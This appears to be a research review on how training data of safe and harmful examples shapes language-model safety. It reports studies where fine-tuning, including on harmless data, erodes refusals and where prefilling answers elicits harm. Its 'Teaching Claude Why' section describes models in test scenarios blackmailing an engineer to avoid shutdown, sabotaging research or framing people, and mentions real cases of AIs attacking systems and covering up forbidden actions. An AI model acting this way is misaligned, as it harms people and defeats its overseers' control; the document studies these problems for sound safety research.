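In the 2025 paper, a single step of preference training on one pair of answers made the preferred answer more likely, along with versions of it that used synonyms or small rewordings. Unrelated answers barely changed. This helps when the similar answers are also good. For example, an assistant that learns to archive one kind of log will probably archive another kind too. But similar wording is weak evidence that two answers will have similar consequences.

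### Right answers and plausible wrong ones

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured how well a model learns to reject wrong answers when trained only on right ones. They used ARC, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions, and fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral-7B on 6,615 questions with their correct answers. Its accuracy on other questions rose from 60% to 66%. Correct answers became more likely and text from unrelated subjects became less likely, but the likelihood of plausible wrong answers hardly fell.

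They then trained a second copy of the model, the negative head, on the same questions with wrong answers picked at random from the options, so it learns to give wrong answers. The combined system scores each option by subtracting the second copy's log-probability from the first's, which ranks the options by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the question is which substance is a compound. The first copy gives "table salt" 20% and "salt water" 25%, so on its own it picks the wrong option. If the second copy gives them 10% and 50%, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the system correctly picks table salt.

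The combined system reached 81%. Most of the gain came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points and took eight more updates. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point. The system did almost as well when the first copy had no fine-tuning. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much information about the test questions, so the model must already have known most of the answers. Fine-tuning on right answers had not made it use that knowledge to reject the wrong ones.

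Plausible wrong answers helped most. But the system still reached about 70% with unrelated wrong answers from a different test. Around 4 of the 15 points gained over ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from something more general than recognising mistakes, such as correcting for options that sound likely after any question.

The design works only when someone has listed the possible answers, because the system can't easily write its own. All the tests were therefore multiple choice, but an assistant that composes commands has no such list. The tests also covered mistakes in school science, which aren't harms. The study is still useful here because it separates the two kinds of training data, which most training methods mix. It suggests that an assistant could still produce a plausible harmful command after training on thousands of safe ones.

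### How training on refusals can produce compliance

Preference training may not solve this problem, even though it includes answers to avoid as well as answers to give. DPO rewards only a growing gap between the two, so both can become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement* and study where the lost probability goes.

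In their simplest experiment, a model reads a statement and replies in one word whether it agrees. They trained each model on a single prompt with a single pair of words. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes", which wasn't in the pair, was among the words whose probability rose most.

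A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model places words on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The starting probabilities are 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training has to push the hidden state up the scale. A push of 2 changes each word's score by twice its position, so "Yes" gains 2, "No" loses 2 and "Never" loses 3. The new probabilities are 75% for "Yes", 24% for "No" and 1% for "Never". By DPO's measure the training has worked, because "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times.

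Razin and colleagues derive the same result for real models, which use thousands of numbers per word instead of one. The preferred word tends to lose more probability when its numbers resemble those of the rejected word. Words gain probability when their numbers point in the direction of the difference between the preferred word's numbers and the rejected word's, and this direction can have little to do with what the preferred word means.

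The same thing happened when they tried to make models safer. They took unsafe requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, had a model write two answers to each, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. They fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing.

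Refusal rates dropped even in a separate run that used only the pairs with two refusals. A developer who checked that data by hand would have found thousands of words of refusals and might have expected a more cautious model. Training on pairs with two compliant answers also lowered refusal rates.

### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar its two answers are in the model's hidden states. On a large public preference dataset, ranking groups of pairs by this score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of their preferred answers fell during training. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict this drop. When they trained on only the 5% of safety pairs with the least similar answers, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the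 rates drop again.

Adding an imitation term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer prevented the drop, but increased refusals less than filtering did. Training on more distinct answers, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, also avoided the problem.

Researchers have since proposed changes to the training method itself:

- *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition under which the preferred answer is sure to rise, which is that its log-probability responds more strongly to changes in the model's weights than the rejected answer's does.
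- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts how hard training pushes the rejected answer down, depending on how likely the two answers currently are.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with other measures of distance.
- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes to the model that raise the preferred answer and lower the rejected one at the same time. It still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct methods.

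Even if training keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling, the probability taken from the rejected answer can go to a harmful one. Suppose a model gives a preferred refusal 50% of the time, a rejected refusal 40% and a compliant answer 10%. Training could hold the preferred refusal at 50%, cut the rejected one to 5% and raise compliance to 45%, more than four times its original rate. Training on pairs where a refusal is preferred to a compliant answer avoids this particular outcome because it pushes compliance down directly.

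### Losing refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Many developers start from a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on ordinary tasks. Their data contain no harmful requests, so the training loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses them. The weights that produce the refusals change anyway, because the model also uses them for other answers.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on versions of two general question-and-answer datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more than the original.

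The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, five training runs that differed only in their seed produced models that fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of requests. A developer who trains one model and tests it once could easily misjudge how much safety it has lost, or credit a remedy with an improvement that came from the seed.

Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage, and with one of the two collections the model became slightly safer after one pass. They conclude that the new content matters more than the process of fine-tuning. Theory supports this, because when a model starts training on its own responses, the first updates average out to zero. Training on answers written by other people does shift the model on average, and that shift can make it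 less likely to refuse.

The effect also occurs outside general conversation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, although harmful data did more damage. Its remedy limits how much training can alter the internal structure that produces refusals. This preserved much more safety while the models still learned the mathematics. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that refusal depends on a mechanism near the model's output, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this mechanism without destroying it. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and why developers can recover them.

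Training could weaken the company assistant's refusals in the same way. In all 10,000 sessions, an administrator receives a request and carries it out. The log contains no request that should have been refused, such as a stranger asking for a colleague's password. After training, an assistant that used to refuse such requests might be more willing to fulfil them, even though every recorded action was safe.

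### Knowing what is harmful and avoiding it

A model that stops refusing may still be able to tell which requests are harmful. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on three code-writing models in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. To remove the models' refusals, they fine-tuned them on harmful examples. The models then complied with 97 to 98% of requests in a test of harmful coding tasks.

To see what the models still represented, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones using the activations at the end of each request. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the later layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, and the curves before and after fine-tuning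 were almost the same.

This is good evidence that the information remains in the model, but weaker evidence about what the model does with it. A probe can detect differences between two sets of requests even if the model never uses those differences. Tian and colleagues also trained a new probe for each version of each model, so the results don't establish that the original safety mechanism remained intact.

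Their data were also harmful, whereas most developers who accidentally remove a model's refusals train on harmless data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) studies that case in models that take speech as input. Across three models, fine-tuning on the harmless recordings most similar to harmful ones raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The models could still detect harm, but they no longer refused.

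Starting a refusal and keeping to it over a whole answer are evidently different skills. In one of the models they tested, Tian and colleagues found 32 requests for which the probability of opening with a refusal was above 90%. For 22 of these, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content anyway.

In their remedy, the company that provides the model uses the same eight safety prompts throughout a customer's fine-tuning. On these prompts, training keeps the first token's probabilities close to the original model's and also teaches the complete refusal. This lowered the average success rate of harmful requests by 72 percentage points compared with fine-tuning without a defence. A model can't learn what malware is from eight prompts, so they probably help it keep applying what it had already learned.

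In terms of reward and cost, a language model trained only on safe answers has something like an estimate of the cost, but its policy doesn't depend on that estimate. Imitation doesn't train it to, because every recorded action is safe. The cost is therefore zero throughout the data, and a policy that ignores the cost predicts those actions as well as one that takes it into account.

### When good examples do transfer

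Some training on good behaviour does change how a model behaves in situations far from the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For instance, a model working as an email assistant might find evidence that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, then use the affair to blackmail the engineer.

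Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model didn't use tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the models' misbehavior. They tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

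| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the closest to learning from safe behaviour alone. Each of about 10,000 examples showed an assistant passing up a harmful option very similar to those in the tests, and training on them removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. The researchers got the better answers in the third row by giving the model extra instructions about its values while it wrote them, then deleting the instructions before training. In these answers, the assistant still passed up the harmful option but was more likely to discuss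 why.

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of near-copies while using about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the user is the one who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations less like the tests.

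The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The model that improved was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it could explain what was wrong with these choices, when given the right text, before it reliably avoided them.

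Each of these safe examples describes a tempting option and explains why it would be wrong, so the answers supply much of the information about harm that a bare record of safe actions leaves out. The company's log contains no such explanations, because an administrator who archives old files doesn't also record why deleting the customer database would have been a bad idea.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed the constitution and others were stories about AIs that behave well, but none were specifically about blackmail. With a large, well-made set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools to conversations about harmful requests brought a further small improvement, which suggests that varied training situations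 help too.

The researchers note that their tests cover a few specific scenarios, that their experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and that nobody fully understands why documents work better than conversations. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

Later experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions that weren't allowed. Lindsey writes that the company increasingly needs to study models' internals to find the causes of such behaviour and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. These cases are compatible with the experiments from May, in which some training sets transferred to certain tests, but training on 10,000 plausible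 examples could produce little transfer. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully predict how their methods will work in new settings.

### How pretraining may supply the missing cost

Pretraining data includes accounts of deleted databases, the people who lost their data and the administrators who had to explain the loss. It also includes rules, court cases and stories about many kinds of people, careful and reckless. Fine-tuning may therefore only need to indicate which kind of person the assistant should resemble, without teaching the consequences of each harmful act.

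Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two characters the assistant might have. The careful one avoids harm in general, and the reckless one does whatever finishes the task. Both would archive old files when a disk is full, so any number of ordinary tickets like this leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the careful character would turn down a harmful shortcut 99% of the time and the reckless one 60% of the time, ten dilemmas in which the assistant turns one down shift the odds to (0.99/0.6)¹⁰, or about 150 to 1, in favor of the careful character. The model should then also avoid deleting the customer database, because the careful character would, even though none of the examples mentioned it.

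But a third character could turn down shortcuts only in dilemmas like these ten and be reckless everywhere else. The ten examples fit this character as well as they fit the careful one. Answers that give general reasons fit the third character less well, which may be why reasons and advice transferred better than near-copies of the tests. This calculation only illustrates what training might do, since gradient descent doesn't explicitly weigh characters against one another.

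Some evidence supports this picture. Anthropic's *persona selection model* starts from the observation that AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default, even where developers haven't trained them to. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on, because the fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values.

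A model can also learn the wrong character from its pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on expectations from pretraining. Given a dramatic scenario about an AI facing shutdown, it may continue the story as science fiction often does. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the Claude character.

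Pretraining also can't teach a model about harms that nobody wrote about. A model may have learned that deleting a customer database is a disaster, but one company's only copy of last week's orders could be in a table called tmp_2. Public text doesn't mention that table, though it describes thousands of temporary tables that were safe to delete.

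## Does it help to show a model examples of harm?

Developers can deliberately add harmful text to the training data instead of relying on what a model learned about harm before fine-tuning. In theory, labelled negative examples make it possible to detect errors that correct examples alone can't reveal. But a language model learns mainly by predicting its training text, so it may also learn to produce the harm. For example, an assistant may need to read about deleted customer databases to recognise a command that would delete one, but training on hundreds of transcripts of such deletions also gives it practice in writing the command.

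### Toxic text in pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the pretraining data of Olmo-1B, a small open language model. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, with two training runs at each level. The models then continued prompts from ToxiGen, a benchmark about minority groups, and an automated tool scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

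| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it generates text. The researchers use labelled examples to find a direction in the activations that separates toxic text from harmless text, then shift the activations away from the toxic side. Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic under every treatment when both models were treated the same way.

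Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. Its prediction loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Training on toxic data still gave the better result, because medium steering brought the 4chan model to a toxicity score of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85. On a second benchmark, its advantage under weak steering was smaller, with a score of 20.1 against the clean model's 24.8.

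DPO gained more than 11 points from the toxic text, while supervised fine-tuning gained less than two. DPO may have gained more because it trains on rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so it can use what the model knows about bad text. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only good answers. In the likelihood-ratio experiment on science questions, training on right answers likewise left much of a model's knowledge of wrong ones unused.

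### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues suggest that a model represents toxicity more separately from other concepts when it is trained on more toxic text. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, where 1 means they are identical. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from informal speech, which the developer didn't want. With an overlap of 0.3, this side effect is 0.3 units.

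One test of the idea used a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped heavily with those of other patterns. The overlap fell towards the average for the other patterns as the group became more common.

Researchers trained probes to recognise toxic text from the activations of individual attention heads in Olmo-1B. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher when the model was trained with 25% toxic text than with none. However, more heads had unusually high accuracy, and steering acts on only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. This fits the explanation, but the study doesn't measure overlap directly in the language model.

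The models were small and were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, and C4 is cleaner than much pretraining data. The experiment therefore supports not removing all toxic text more strongly than it supports adding more. The experiment also concerns offensive language, which a model can avoid by changing its tone, whereas recognising that a database command is dangerous requires knowing what the command does.

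### Warnings are also text to predict

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by labelling each bad example. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code that was either presented as correct or wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Each training set also contained clean code. Enkhbayar then asked the models to do ordinary programming tasks, such as writing a database query.

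| Fine-tuning data | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without warnings | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Clean code only | 10.0% |

Every answer from the model trained on warnings contained a warning. It had learned to write a warning followed by the code that the warning was about.

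The percentages in the table are all consistent with 30 answers per condition. If that was the sample size, the experiment could have missed a 20-point reduction from the warnings, and the result for descriptions could be chance. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be chance.

The training loss explains the rise. For a request x, a warning w and insecure code c, supervised fine-tuning minimises

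−ln π(w|x) − ln π(c|x,w)

The first term makes the warning more likely after the request, and the second makes the insecure code more likely after the warning. No term makes the code less likely. A person reads "do not use" as an instruction about what follows, but in this loss it is only context for predicting the next token.

The same would happen if the company added 100 staged deletions to its log, each with a warning before it. Each example would train the assistant to type the command. If it later wrote the warning as a comment and the command on the next line, the computer would ignore the comment and run the command.

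Another explanation Enkhbayar offers is that the model represents warning about insecure code and writing it in the same way. In a second small model, an internal feature linked to running code was about equally active whether the answer warned about insecure code or just wrote it, and much less active for secure code. This is weak evidence, because both kinds of answer contained insecure code and the feature could simply be detecting that code.

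### Labels that a developer can use

Labels can help if the developer controls them when the model is in use. In an earlier method that Li and colleagues included in their comparison, each training post starts with a statement that it is or isn't toxic. At test time, the developer starts the text with "This is a non-toxic post". This cut the ToxiGen score of a model trained on C4 from 41.4 to 19.0, although the score on the second benchmark fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. The model still learns to write toxic posts after the toxic label, but the developer supplies the non-toxic label instead. Enkhbayar's model wrote its own warnings, so the developer didn't have this control.

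A label can also come after the text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split pretraining documents into passages and used a small classifier to add the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the end of each one. They followed each "Unsafe" label with an end-of-document token. The model therefore learns to predict the label from the text, rather than harmful text from a label as it does when the warning comes first. This gives it practice at judging the preceding text and stopping if it is unsafe.

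The experiment used an artificial world of invented drugs, where a harmful request asks which drug would cause a given injury. One model's training data left out answers to such questions but described what each drug does, so the model could work backwards from the injury to the drug. An attacker who wrote the first word or so of the answer got a harmful response 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Removing every mention of injuries brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions to 53.9%. With verdicts, the two rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

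The verdicts also appeared in the later fine-tuning data, so the result can't be credited entirely to the pretraining change. But the artificial world shows that a model can infer a harmful answer from individually harmless facts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) similarly reports that image generators still produced some unsafe pictures when their training data contained none, and attributes this to the models' ability to combine elements of safe pictures.

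### Training that pushes probability down

Some training objectives do lower the probability of marked text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced one to stop language models from repeating themselves. With a standard method of choosing words, 43% of the short word sequences in their model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For a recorded token y and a marked token c, *unlikelihood training* minimises

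−ln π(y|x) − α ln(1 − π(c|x))

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is zero when c has zero probability and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The setting α controls the weight of the second term.

Suppose the assistant favours deleting the customer database when a disk is full. The recorded answer is to archive old files, and a developer has marked deleting the database as bad. Nobody has marked a third option, deleting the backups. The table shows how strongly a training step with α = 1 pushes each command's score up or down, if each command is treated as one token.

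| Command | Current probability | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files (recorded) | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Delete the database (marked) | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Delete the backups (unmarked) | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The extra term doubles the downward push on the marked command. But it also turns the push on the unmarked one from downward to upward, because the probability taken from deletion must go to other commands. Welleck and colleagues derive this effect for any token that is neither recorded nor marked. With α = 1, it occurs whenever the marked token's probability exceeds one half.

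The push also fades as the marked command becomes rare, falling to only −0.02 at a probability of 1%, which keeps training stable. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss for the marked command would instead give a push of −0.99 at that probability, and the loss could keep falling forever. But the gentler objective does little about an action that is already rare but would be disastrous.

Repetition is easy to mark because a program can find repeated phrases in the model's own output and penalise them. Harm is harder to mark because it depends on context. For example, whether a command that deletes a database table is harmful depends on which table it deletes, so somebody has to know which tables matter.

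### Documents about AI that declines

A positive example can also contain negative ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. One model was trained on the ordinary data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

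The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the rest. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
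|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the difference lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by two to four points.

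The helpful documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, much like the reasoned answers in *Teaching Claude Why*. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained without AI discussion did worse because its training data contained hardly any examples of such choices.

However, every version of the documents included the rejected option, so the study doesn't show how much that option contributed. The good behaviour alone might have been enough. The documents also match the test closely, with an average of about 2,800 for each covered question. Fictional stories about good AI, set in very different situations, helped much less. In the test, a model only chooses between two written options, so guessing would score 50%.

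After further training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI picked the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did, though more often than the model trained on text about good behaviour. Tice and colleagues link this to the finding on toxic text, since something a model represents clearly may be easier to suppress in later training. But they trained only one model of each kind.

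A later study found that this kind of training is easy to override. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for a fictional trading company, either by a charter of seven rules or by profit. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

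The equivalent for the company would be about 200 of its 10,000 sessions. A real log could easily contain that many sessions in which an administrator cut corners to close a ticket, and nobody would have marked them as bad examples.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The large model followed these two in 53% of cases if it had read the charter documents and in 19% if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them. The rules were invented, so pretraining couldn't have prepared the models for them, and models might follow rules against familiar harms more often.

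### Removing knowledge has a different aim

Filtering looks much more successful in studies that try to keep a model from knowing something. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which documents on biology had been filtered. These models did far worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated ones. They still resisted learning this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while protections added after pretraining failed much sooner. But the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. Adding documents with false biology brought no convincing benefit beyond filtering.

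*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. A model can easily produce rude text because it has learned all the words and its training data includes arguments between people.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing power.

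They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the others. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it. But the document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

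Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. This is much like the cautious default in offline reinforcement learning and has the same limitation. Filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily allow one and forbid the other. Refusing the unfamiliar would also be little use to the company's assistant, which has to know how to delete tables to do its job.

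### Why the results conflict

No study has separately varied the stage of training, the framing, the objective and the amount of harmful data in the same model, so reconciling the findings on toxic text and insecure code is partly guesswork. But they agree more than they seem to. Without further intervention, models trained on either were more likely to produce the harm. Toxic text helped only after a prompt, steering or DPO pushed the model away from toxicity.

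The two studies differ on how well such treatments work. Enkhbayar found that prompts asking for secure code had no effect. Switching off four suspect internal features while the model generated code left the rate of insecure code at 88%, but switching them off during fine-tuning brought it to 0%. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that the insecure code came in the last stage of training, as a pattern for the model to imitate, whereas the 4chan text was a small part of the other model's training data.

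*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* gives more direct evidence on timing. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added modified harmful web text to the safe training data from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. They rewrote some passages to explain the danger and marked some as unsafe. They turned others into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, a technique from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025).

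With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, and the models that started getting the modified text 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest. With a search that discards continuations likely to lead to the unsafe marker, starting at 0% worked best. An early start also gave the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text. Starting earlier meant more modified text in total, but safety under ordinary generation didn't simply improve with the amount.

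The framing of the examples also matters, and an instruction to misbehave can work better than a warning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on insecure code with a prompt that told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. After training, when that prompt was removed, the models rarely showed the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause. In a separate paper of the same name, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with feedback that favoured playful and brief answers. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model later became playful but not brief.

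Instructions probably work differently from Enkhbayar's warnings because the developer can leave an instruction out of the prompt after training, while the warnings were part of the answer that the model learned to write. Instructions don't remove the behaviour either. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and a prompt that merely mentioned writing insecure code did so to some extent.

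The amounts of data are hard to compare. For steering, 10% toxic text worked best, and larger shares helped less. For DPO, 10% and 15% worked about equally well. For a model this small, 10% is roughly two billion tokens. The documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of a much larger dataset, or 5.5 billion tokens. But in the trading game, 164 short examples were enough to reverse the effect of 190 million tokens. Evidently, a few examples of what to do, given late in training, can outweigh a very large amount of earlier text about what not to do.
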